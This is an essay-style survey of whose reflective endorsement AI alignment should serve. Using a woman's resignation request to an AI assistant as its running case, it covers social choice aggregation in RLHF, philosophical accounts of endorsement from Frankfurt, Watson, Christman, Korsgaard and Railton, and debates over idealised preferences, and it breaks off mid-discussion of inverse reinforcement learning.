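# Whose reflective endorsement should count: individual autonomy and aggregated preferences in AI alignment and rights-based governance

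## The question and the notions it needs

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with what people intend, want or value. Those are different things, and people disagree with one another and with their earlier selves, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide what it should serve. Some answers rely on reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of a desire, choice or outcome after thinking it over under stated conditions, such as having the relevant facts and enough time. This appeals because people often want things on impulse that they would disown a week later. But a developer who takes this approach still has to decide whose reflection counts, and somebody has to work out how the reflection would end. Some writers would give each person the final say on certain matters, while others would combine everyone's endorsement into one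 answer. The dispute draws on political philosophy and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

### A resignation letter

Suppose a woman with a secure job in a hospital accounts office asks an AI assistant late one evening to help her resign and move into a religious community. She wants the resignation letter that night. After a few calm months, she would still want to go, but would take a year's unpaid leave first. Her parents and brother think she should drop the idea. Most people, if polled, would tell her to keep the job and visit the community at weekends. The assistant can write the letter, draft a request for leave instead, ask her some questions or try to talk her out of it.

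There are three separate questions here. The first is which attitude counts, the wish she has tonight or the judgement she would reach later. The second is whose attitude counts, hers alone or her family's and the public's as well. The third, which is easy to overlook, is who determines what the attitude is. Her judgement after some calm months does not exist yet. She could find it out by waiting, the assistant could predict it from her messages, and her brother may claim to know her better than she knows herself. A designer could decide that only her own reflective judgement matters and then have the assistant act on its forecast of that judgement. The decision would nominally rest on her endorsement, but she would have had no part in making it.

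### Four kinds of preference

A revealed preference is one inferred from a person's behaviour. The woman has gone to work every weekday for nine years, so an observer might infer that she prefers the job. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, which is to leave. An informed preference is what she would want if she had the relevant facts and reasoned well about how to achieve her aims. Perhaps she does not know that part of her pension becomes hers only in March, and would choose to leave in April if she did. A reflective preference is the one she has, or would have, after examining the desire itself. She might notice that a quarrel with her manager is strengthening her wish to go, ask whether she still endorses that wish, and settle on the year's leave.

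Informed and reflective preferences both involve idealisation, which means imagining what people would prefer if they had more facts, better reasoning or more time. The two can still differ. Iason Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, with reference to Hume, that someone with full information and sound means-to-end reasoning could still pursue any end, including harm to themselves or others. Reflecting in the fuller sense also means questioning the ends themselves, though philosophers disagree about what it is to approve of one's own desire.

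These are not four measurements of one quantity stored in her head. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review work in psychology and economics and describe preferences as layered: momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values are all present at once and sometimes conflict. They also stress that asking people what they prefer influences what they prefer. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when the description gave the survival rate rather than the death rate, although the probabilities were the same. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that people form preferences in new situations through reflection, so a guided dialogue can help them work out what they want from an AI system. If that is right, an assistant that questions the woman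 about her plan is helping to form the preference it will later serve, which makes it harder to separate who determines her attitude from what that attitude is.

Preferences also differ in what they are about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern only how one's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which also take in moral and social concerns. It separates both from elicited preferences, which are whatever a given alignment technique collects. Her brother's wish that she stay is a preference about someone else's life, and a method that simply gathers opinions will include it along with hers.

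### What an AI system might serve

Gabriel, who wrote the 2020 paper at the AI company DeepMind, lists six possible alignment targets, or things an AI system might serve. He frames them mostly in terms of one person dealing with one agent. The table applies each target to the resignation.

| Target | The agent does | In the woman's case | An objection Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | writes the letter as ordered | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
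| Expressed intentions | what I mean by telling it | writes a letter that keeps her on good terms with the hospital | intentions can be misinformed, or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | infers from nine years at work that she wants to stay | people choose things that harm them, and many motives fit the same behaviour |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if rational and informed | suggests leaving in April | harmful ends survive good information |
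| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for me | weighs her health, security, friendships and autonomy | what is in my interest may still be wrong |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | depends on whose morality it follows | people disagree about values and about who may select them |

The first three targets take people as they are. Informed preferences presuppose some reflection, because somebody has to correct the preferences people display, but the correction covers only facts and reasoning, not people's ends. An expert could in principle establish what is good for a person without asking her, so well-being requires no reflection on her part. Values may or may not involve reflection, since a person may have examined her moral beliefs for years or simply inherited them.

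Reflective endorsement first appears explicitly in Gabriel's own conclusion. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. On this proposal, people endorse a set of rules for everyone, which differs from one person endorsing a choice about her own life and can conflict with it. After long thought, a society might approve of a rule that assistants should discourage people from giving up secure jobs, and the woman might, after equally long thought, reject what the rule does to her.

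### Standing, measurement, aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines the proposal that an AI system should act on the aggregate ethical views of society. He thinks the proposal has a weak foundation because society has no single aggregate view. The result depends on three decisions the designer makes.

Standing concerns whose views the process includes. Baum's example is a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its passengers, or slower, which saves energy and suits nearly everyone else. If the car learns its driving style only from its passengers, the people outside it have no standing.

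Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each included person's view is. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car guided by a record of her driving would speed, while one guided by her answers to a questionnaire about how she ought to drive would save fuel. Either method could arguably capture her true view. Measured views can vary enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future against the present, which found yearly discount rates from −6 per cent, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing.

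An aggregation rule turns separate views into one. It can fail to give a ranking even with three people and three options. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

Whose attitude counts depends on both standing and aggregation, because a person can have standing but very little weight. If the woman alone has standing, there is nothing to aggregate. Which attitude counts is a question of measurement. Baum also puts idealised preferences under measurement, including coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI serve what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. Anyone measuring idealised views must decide whether people reflect alone or in a group, and for how long. Baum doubts that the resulting views are always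 better than people's original ones.

This scheme has no separate heading for who determines the attitude. Part of that question falls under measurement, where Baum discusses proxies, people who speak for those who cannot speak for themselves. Another part falls to the designers, who have to settle all these matters in advance. He argues that they cannot leave the choice to the AI, because the choice concerns how the AI would choose. He compares this to the history of the vote, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to give it to them. The question should be kept separate from measurement in general because accuracy does not settle who has the final say. Asking the woman again in six months and forecasting her answer tonight might yield the same result, and a designer who cared only about accuracy could treat them as equivalent, but only asking her gives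 her the final say.

### How many raters become one signal

These choices arise in practice because of how developers train language models, the systems behind AI assistants. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then uses their picks to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response *y* a single score *r*(*y*). In this model, the chance that a rater prefers *y* to another response *z* depends only on the difference *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*), not on who the rater is. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When the disagreements reflect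 real differences between raters, fitting the score amounts to applying a voting rule.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identified the rule as the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The result holds exactly in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and no constraint on the scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Each option earns a point whenever a person places it above another. Red gets seven points (two from each of the first two people and one from each of the other three), blue gets six (two from each of the three who put it first), and green gets two. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Borda rewards broad acceptability, and whether that is a fault depends on what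 one wants from the rule.

A more basic difficulty is that raters who compare possible replies to the woman's request are judging how an assistant should treat a stranger. The data don't include her own endorsement, either tonight or later, unless somebody asks her.

Preference data are still used in training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the material for reinforcement learning. Developers also rely on written principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions from the company, the developer and the user in that order. Someone still chose the principles and the ranking, even though neither document works by averaging votes.

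### Two positions, and some between them

On one view, each person has an individual sphere, a set of matters on which her own endorsement is final. The woman's family and the public may advise her, but their preferences carry no weight in the decision, however many people share them. Gabriel gives this idea its usual form: rights are claims by individuals against collectives, and they resist aggregation. Anyone who holds this view has to say where the sphere ends. If the woman supports her mother with her wages, for example, it is less obvious that the decision to resign is hers alone.

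On the other view, everyone's endorsement is an input to one collective answer about how AI systems should behave. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) defends a version in which the alignment target is the will of humanity. The argument is that choosing a target for all AI systems, or for a single all-powerful one, effectively means choosing humanity's future, so if humanity ought to choose its own future, it must choose the target. This argument is strongest for systems that affect everybody. It is less clear how far it applies to one woman's working life, and the paper allows for "local" systems with narrower targets.

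The two views may recommend the same reply to her. A collective could decide, after due deliberation, that assistants should help adults who want to leave their jobs. The views would diverge if the collective later reversed that decision. Someone who believes in an individual sphere would say that the new rule wrongs her. On the collective view, she could complain that the procedure was unfair or that people had deliberated badly, but not that the collective had no right to decide the question.

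Many positions lie in between. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, not as the final standard, partly because majority preference can conflict with individual liberty. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes systems that first draw out each person's reflective preferences and then combine them into one representative statement. This gives individuals a say in what their attitude is but no final authority over the outcome. Halpern and colleagues describe reward models fitted to individual users and report calls to limit such tailoring, since it can narrow what people see and entrench what they already think. An older compromise is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel cites it as a way to combine personal direction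 with fixed constraints. In the case of the resignation, her parents may well say that losing her to the community harms them, and the principle is of little use to an assistant until somebody decides whether that counts as harm.

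## What it means to endorse a preference on reflection

The woman who wants to leave her hospital job may approve of that wish tonight and still approve of it next spring. Philosophers disagree about what this approval consists in. One group looks at how her desires are arranged, another at how she came to have them, and a third at the sort of person she takes herself to be. A fourth asks what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. These approaches give the same answer for most everyday choices, so it is easy to miss that they rest on different ideas.

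### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or concentrate on one's work. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug in order to understand them better. The doctor does not want to act on the craving, and may take care to keep the drug out of reach.

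Frankfurt's best-known examples are addicts who share the same physical condition. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants his desire to refrain to win, but it always loses. The wanton addict has the cravings but doesn't care which of his desires prevails, though Frankfurt allows that he can reason well about how to get the drug. The willing addict wants his craving to move him, and according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if a desire to abstain took over.

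On this hierarchical account, to endorse a desire is to have a second-order volition, which means wanting that desire to be the one that moves you to act. The willing addict endorses his desire for the drug and the unwilling addict does not, though both take it. An addict can endorse his desire without thinking the drug is good for him or being able to stop.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asks why a second-order volition, which is itself a desire, should have any special authority. Adding it to a conflict of desires only adds another competing desire. Suppose the woman wants to resign and wants that desire to move her, but also wants to be the kind of person who is moved by caution. Her second-order desires now conflict too. She could form a third-order desire that favors one of them, but the same question would arise about that desire, and she might not care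 which of her higher-order desires wins.

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He replied that a person can end the series without arbitrariness by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, because a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask at any higher level. Watson objects that if "decisive" only means that she refuses to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary. He adds that if the commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary, because she could commit herself directly to a course of action without first forming a desire about a desire. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt argued instead that identification requires a person to be satisfied with her desires, in the sense of having no interest in changing them. Satisfaction is not another desire that needs approval, so the regress stops. But people can also lose interest in changing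 themselves because they are exhausted or depressed, and it would be odd to treat that as endorsement.

Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. These make up her valuational system, which produces judgements about what to do all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act, and she acts unfreely when it moves her to do something other than what she judges best. Watson adds that people facing a decision usually ask what is most worth doing, and seldom which of their desires they want to act on. Their second-order volitions tend to follow from their answer to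 the first question.

This explains authority better than the hierarchy did. A person can reject some of her values, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, so she cannot disown the whole set and still have a point of view. It also helps distinguish values from feelings that look like them. Watson mentions someone who is reluctant to move away from her family and feels guilty at the thought, though her reluctance comes entirely from her upbringing and she no longer judges that she ought to stay. Her guilt alone does not show that she values staying. Watson admits that it is difficult to tell from a person's behaviour whether she values something or only desires it.

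Judgements of value can also leave a choice open. The woman may think that hospital work and religious life are equally worthwhile. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes Michael Bratman's answer, which is that a person can commit to a higher-order policy for governing herself that settles what her value judgements left open. Callard's own, more basic objection is to Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard together, whom she calls theorists of "self-endorsement". She argues that people can only endorse things from the standpoint of values they already hold. By checking those values for coherence, the woman could at most learn that she ought to value prayer, which she can accept without yet valuing it. Someone drawn to a religious life that she only half understands is trying to acquire values, and in Callard's view she neither identifies with the new outlook nor is alienated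 from it.

### Where the desire came from, and who the person is

Unlike Frankfurt's levels and Watson's two systems, John Christman's account of autonomy is historical. In its later form, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), a person's desire is autonomous if she has ordinary competence and would not feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on it in light of how it arose. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that she could not accept the desire as part of her own life story. The imagined reflection must not itself be the product of distorting influences. This test is weaker than endorsement, since people can be at ease with a trait without positively approving of it. A man may find his love of his home town slightly silly, learn that it comes from childhood summers, and feel no wish to be rid of it.

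If the woman learned that her interest in the community began with a friend's example, she would probably be content with that. If she learned that a recruiter had identified her as lonely and arranged a series of "chance" meetings, she might want nothing more to do with the idea.

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), connects endorsement to identity. A self-conscious being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to treat it as a reason. To decide, she asks whether acting on it fits a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as mother, nurse or believer. She endorses the desire if she finds that it fits. Callard suggests that Korsgaard might say of Frankfurt's addict that he endorses, or fails to endorse, the practical identity of being an addict.

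A person can give up many of these identities, and they can conflict, as when the woman has reason to stay as a good daughter and reason to go as a believer. Korsgaard therefore argues that one identity underlies the rest. In her view, anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, by which she means valuing themselves as a being who needs reasons. Consistency then requires them to value humanity in other people. If she is right, reflection has a fixed moral limit, whatever a person's particular identities. This argument is also the most disputed part of the theory, because a critic can accept that people need reasons but deny that this need is something to value.

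### The fully informed adviser

These accounts ask whether a desire is really the person's own. The ideal adviser account asks what is good for her, and gives the answer to an improved version of herself. It is one member of a family with a common form:

*X is good for A if and only if A would favour X after idealisation I.*

Theories in this family differ over *I*. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's competent judges. For Mill, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, apart from any moral considerations, that one is better for her. Henry Sidgwick asked what someone would desire if they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like. Bernard Williams, who was writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David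 Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Theorists also usually count only some of a person's informed desires as what she "favours", because a fully informed woman might still prefer to give a kidney to her brother, which doesn't make the operation good for *her*.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a person with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and no errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed self would want for herself, because the two selves know different things. A woman who knew everything about a community would not want to spend a weekend there to find out what it is like, since she would learn nothing, but she might well want her uninformed self to make the visit.

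Williams supplied the standard example of what idealisation corrects. A man who wants a gin and tonic believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, so he wants to mix its contents with tonic and drink the mixture. The bottle actually contains petrol. Let *X* be drinking what is in his glass, and let *I* be the removal of false beliefs. Once he knows about the petrol, he no longer wants to drink it, so *X* fails the test, though he still wants a gin and tonic. Frankfurt's test would not detect the mistake, because the man may be perfectly happy to be moved by his desire to drink from that glass.

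The example is persuasive partly because the man's end stays fixed and the new information corrects only his choice of means. Sobel describes a different sort of case, in which someone has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. Here information creates a new desire. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, thinks a theory can do without such imagined desires by relying on what a person already wants for its own sake. The pineapple would then be good for her because she already wants pleasant tastes. It is much less clear whether this approach can cover larger changes, such as coming to care about prayer.

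### Three hard cases

The accounts lead to different verdicts in less ordinary cases. In the first, a manipulator secretly gives the woman a strong desire to join the community, along with a second-order volition in favour of that desire. The second involves a preference adapted to oppression. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has fitted it, often without noticing, to the few options open to her. In an example from Thomas Hill's essay on servility, which Jonathan Knutzen (2020) discusses in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, a wife wears the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, hardly forms any interests or ideals of her own, and is glad and proud to live this way. The law does not compel her to do so, so suppose also that she grew up where girls had no other prospects and learned to want the one life on offer. In the third case, a man has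 never asked himself whether he should want what he wants.

The table shows whether each account treats the preference as having authority.

| Account | Implanted desire and endorsement | Preference adapted to oppression | Person who never reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (Frankfurt) | yes | yes, if she wants her deference to move her | no |
| Historical (Christman) | no, if she would feel alienated on learning the truth | depends on how she would react to its history | yes, if he would not feel alienated |
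| Practical identity (Korsgaard) | yes, if the manipulator altered her identity as well | yes, unless the deference denies her own worth | tacitly, when he acts from a role he values |
| Ideal adviser (Railton) | only if it survives full information | only if it survives full information | yes, if his informed self would want it for him |

Manipulation causes the most trouble for the hierarchical account, because the manipulator has supplied exactly the arrangement of desires that the account requires. Frankfurt accepted in later work that the causes of a person's identification with a desire make no difference. Watson's version has the same problem if the manipulator implants values, as does Korsgaard's if the manipulator implants an identity. Her appeal to humanity might exclude some implanted attitudes, such as contempt for other people, but it would do so because of their content, regardless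 of their origin.

Christman's account was designed for this kind of case, but a thorough manipulator could also make the woman indifferent to discovering the manipulation. Christman can reply that her indifference does not count because it comes from a distorting influence. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on a list of distorting influences rather than on her reaction alone. Railton's test requires full information, which would include the fact of the manipulation, but an implanted love of prayer need not rest on any false belief. She might learn everything and still love prayer, and her preference would then pass Railton's test.

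Philosophers disagree about the deferential wife for reasons the table only partly captures. Knutzen reports that on views such as Gerald Dworkin's she is autonomous, because she freely chooses her deference. In support of this view, her situation does not seem to call for outsiders to intervene, as a slave's would. Others, including Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund, think autonomy requires some independence of mind and that she lacks it. On Christman's test, the answer depends largely on whether she sees her upbringing as an injustice. Korsgaard's account offers a stronger objection to her deference if she treats her own ends as worthless, but devotion to a husband need not go that far. Railton's informed self would know vividly what other lives are like, which she does not. But that self starts from her current desires, and if these have adapted deeply enough to her circumstances, knowledge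 may not change them.

Knutzen himself objects to any account that defines autonomy purely by structure or procedure, such as reflective endorsement or coherence among a person's attitudes. On his "reason-first" account, autonomy is mainly a capacity to recognise and act on genuine reasons, and whether a desire is authentically one's own is secondary. One could then say that something is wrong with the wife's deference even if she would endorse it under every test above. But someone has to say what the genuine reasons are. Knutzen acknowledges that such views can look illiberal but argues that they need not be.

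Whether a man who never reflects can endorse his desires depends on whether endorsement must be something he has actually done. Frankfurt holds that it must. If the man has no second-order volitions, he is a wanton, like an animal or a very young child, and endorses nothing. According to course notes at Pomona College, he also lacks free will, since he has no volition for his will to match. Watson is less demanding, because a farmer who has never examined his desires may still hold firm views about how to live. Korsgaard can allow that the farmer endorses his life tacitly, by getting up each morning to do his work. Christman and Railton propose hypothetical tests, which apply to him without difficulty but can attribute to him the result of a process that he never went through and might have disliked.

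### Does a subjectivist have any reason to idealise?

Railton's account is usually read as a form of subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's desires, if they are of the right sort, make things good for her and are not just evidence that those things are good. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that someone who believes this has no principled reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have.

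His main argument, as Sobel presents it, compares desires to a watch. People replace a weak battery because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and the battery would not matter. In the same way, improving a person's desires makes sense only if they are meant to detect what is good for her rather than determine it. The subjectivist must then either stay with actual desires, in which case drinking the petrol is good for the man who wants to, or idealise and, in effect, admit that what is good for people does not depend on their desires.

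Enoch also considered the justification that idealised desires give the right verdicts in particular cases. He replied that many possible theories could do that, so a theory needs some further rationale to be attractive, and adding idealisation just to repair the verdicts is ad hoc. Another justification, from Lewis, is that people already trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch thought this shows only that people treat informed desires as better guides to a value that exists independently of those desires. He conceded that his objection fails against theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of idealisation, including Railton and Lewis, were proposing such a revision, which makes the concession a large one.

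Sobel's own answer is that idealisation gives the person an accurate understanding of what she is choosing. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers would clear her palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours, and they could do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. They are trying to give her an accurate experience of what each flavour is like to eat, and her liking still determines the result. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture is in a sense a desire for the thing as the person imagines it, which is roughly what people mean when they find out the truth and say they never "really" wanted something. A subjectivist who cares about what people want therefore has a reason, from within her own theory, to care whether they understand what it is they want.

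Enoch also held that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist, because the view appeals by tying a person's good to her as she is. Railton had said that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating" to her. Sobel replies that people are not usually alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town, for example, ask locals where to eat and do not find the resulting desires foreign. By contrast, giving authority to all of a person's actual desires would include those she disowns, and Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict shows how bad that would be.

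Enoch maintained his objection in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Another response to him, *Normative Reasons*, draws an analogy with colour. Even if being red is just a matter of looking red to observers, it can still make sense to specify good light and normal eyesight. The article also argues that everyday talk about reasons assumes only that people can get things wrong, not that value is independent of their responses.

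Sobel's answer seems good enough to justify idealising in the petrol case, and probably in the pineapple case, but it justifies less than many proposals need. He grants that the comparison with ice cream becomes more contentious further from matters of taste. He has also argued that a perfect forecast of every possible life may be impossible, which raises the question of whether a person has only one fully informed self. His rationale also covers only accuracy about the options. It supports telling the woman about the pension, the daily routine in the community and how members feel after five years, but not making her more patient, more consistent or more like the person her brother hopes she will become. A theorist who builds those changes into *I* has to defend them in some other way.

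## Whether a person has one set of reflective preferences

Careful reflection might lead the same person to different preferences, although philosophers who idealise usually speak of "the" informed self, as if there could be only one. Suppose the woman with the resignation letter could either spend the winter with the community and then read memoirs by people who left it, or read the memoirs first and arrive already wary. By spring she would know the same facts either way, but one order might leave her wanting to stay for life and the other wanting her old job back. If neither way of reflecting has a better claim to be hers, it is not obvious what an assistant that serves her reflective preferences should do.

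Critics of idealisation can turn this worry into an argument:

1. There are many ways to idealise a person.
2. Some of them produce different preferences.
3. Nothing about the actual person picks out one of them as correct.
4. So there is no single answer to the question of what she would endorse.

Premise 1 is easy to accept, because an idealisation has to specify how much the person learns, in what order, and whether she thinks alone. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the essayist Gwern, reports two difficulties from Loeb (1995) about how much she should learn. If the informed self knows only the science of her day, what is good for her changes as science advances. If there is no limit, she may need several lifetimes to learn everything. A defender could reply that only one idealisation matters, the one in which she knows everything. All the routes would then lead to the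 same end point, if there is one.

### Can one person compare all her lives?

David Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. He later defended idealising against Enoch. The two positions are compatible because accurate understanding may improve a desire even if no single mind can hold all the understanding needed to rank whole lives.

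His argument rests on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Suppose an informed version of the woman tries out her possible lives in sequence and remembers each one. After forty years as a sceptical accountant, she spends forty as a nun. She still has her old doubts in the convent, so she never finds out what the life is like for a nun who has not had them, even though she has to rank that life too.

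According to crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, and a co-author, Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia. The informed self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a devout life, with an outlook shaped by many other lives, may be very unlike being devout. She could end up a poor judge of lives she has led. The process might also drive her mad. A theorist can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the actual woman to speak for her would. Sobel also worries that the informed self might see her old, limited life as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her original self would be better off dead.

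Rosati (1995) reaches a related conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She asks whether anyone could take up a "bird's-eye point of view" over their own possible lives, for example to compare a religious life with secular ones. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes both philosophers as arguing that a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

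Rosati adds that the woman might hear what her informed self wants and object that this person is not really her. Rosati is unsure how strong this objection is, since the informed self could still have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the woman to seek it.

Gwern replies that Sobel demands an evaluator who never makes a mistake, and that no method of judgment would meet that standard. People compare lives well enough without having lived them. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objection. These replies answer the objection for most everyday comparisons, but they also mean giving up the single end point, because someone has to decide how much information to require, and different decisions may lead to different selves.

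Shemmer describes a case in which a person can reasonably reject what his fully informed self wants for him. The informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and then wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer also finds a gap in Railton's account, which defines a person's well-being by what their informed self would want their actual self to want. An informed self who has learned to love expensive wine will not want it for an actual self who cannot taste the difference, so it has to adjust its desires to suit the actual self, but Railton gives no standard for doing this. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the account is supposed to define.

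### Greenie's ideal selves

An example from the debate about subjectivism supports premise 2. A woman called Greenie wants health, happiness, stimulating work and good relationships, and she has a very strong desire to protect the environment. If her factual mistakes were corrected and her desires made coherent, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist at a remote station, a climate scientist in New York or a banker in Brussels who finances green technology. Her desires don't rank any of these lives above the others. She might also become a bomber of power stations who finds the planning absorbing and likes the people she works with. Someone who believes in objective values can reject the bomber's life, but a subjectivist can do so only if Greenie's own desires rule out the violence.

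Perhaps one ideal Greenie can survey all these lives, but if she finds them equally attractive, her advice won't help the actual Greenie choose. If no single mind can survey them all, there are several ideal Greenies, including the bomber and the conservationist, who would be appalled by each other.

One way to choose between Greenie's possible ideal selves is to prefer the one that keeps most of what she already cares about. But the choice could depend on whether her values are compared by number, by strength or by how long she has held them. Favouring her present values is also odd, because the reason for idealising was that present desires are often mistaken.

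Another option is to let the ideal selves vote, perhaps by the Borda count. The moderate careers would probably beat the bombing. The paper by crazy88 and a co-author favours a similar way of finding out what one person values, in which a parliament of simulated versions of her, developed along different paths, vote and trade. They claim only that this would be informative, not that the vote makes something good for her. No member of the parliament will have lived every life, and the choice of members matters. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members picked at random would be insane. Greenie may also have little reason to care which option wins, since her ideal selves could support the same action for contradictory reasons. Under this approach, finding out what even one person wants requires aggregating the preferences of many selves.

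The solution proposed alongside the example lets the actual Greenie choose among her ideal selves. If she could see them all, each with a plan for her life, she would choose one to be, and she should do what that self would want her to do. The chosen self acts as a trustee, free to use its own judgement. One objection is that her ignorance was the reason for idealising in the first place, so it is strange to let her choose. The reply is that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so she will not drink the petrol whichever one she picks.

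This keeps Greenie more closely connected to her own good than the vote does. But it works only if she would respond to the candidates in a definite way, and no actual person could survey them all. If she would choose whichever of the conservationist and the banker she met first, the indeterminacy has only moved from the selves to her choice among them.

### What could select the right procedure

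A defender can accept the first two premises and still reject the third by finding something that makes one idealisation the right one. Facts alone seem unable to do this. Imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it must decide whether it counts as information, in which case her informed self has read it and become an egoist, or as brainwashing, in which case her informed self keeps her current values. Further facts about the book do not settle which it is, for the same reason that Hume's fully informed reasoner could still pursue any end.

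She might instead let her present attitudes decide how to idealise herself. But a person can be as divided about how to reflect as about what to do. This approach also makes her views about method immune to criticism. If she learned that her preferred way of reflecting would lead her to stop loving her family, she could sensibly take this as a reason to distrust it.

A person cannot settle what counts as proper reflection by appealing to the attitudes she would have after proper reflection, because that is circular. A committee that disagrees about voting rules has the same problem if it is told to choose a rule by the best voting procedure. Accepting any procedure that people approve of after going through it would avoid the circularity, but that test is much too easy to pass, since sufficiently thorough brainwashing would leave its victims grateful.

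Critics raise three objections to idealised values, including circularity and indeterminacy. Indeterminacy arises because even a theorist who has chosen a general method must decide where it stops. If ten copies of the woman think for a thousand years, one can fairly ask why not a hundred copies, or why nobody spends another thousand years checking their conclusions. Any limit may introduce error, but without limits the process never produces an answer.

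The remaining objection is that the picture makes people passive, because a hypothetical self has already fixed the woman's values and she only has to find out what they are. If she actually acquired full information and asked what to do, the answer "whatever you would choose with full information" would be useless, because she would still have to choose. On this view, some choices create a person's values, and no earlier fact makes those choices correct. She may even reject her informed self if it turns out to be cruel.

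The last objection supports premise 3 but makes it less alarming. If the woman has not yet settled what kind of person to be, the lack of an answer is not a defect in her. But because there is no answer yet, even a perfect forecaster could predict only how she would choose on that question in different circumstances.

### What behaviour leaves open

Her behaviour alone may not reveal her values. Some of her choices over nine years at work express those values, while others come from tiredness or habit, and an observer would have to separate them. AI researchers attempt something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot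 reveal this function when the observer does not know how rational the person is.

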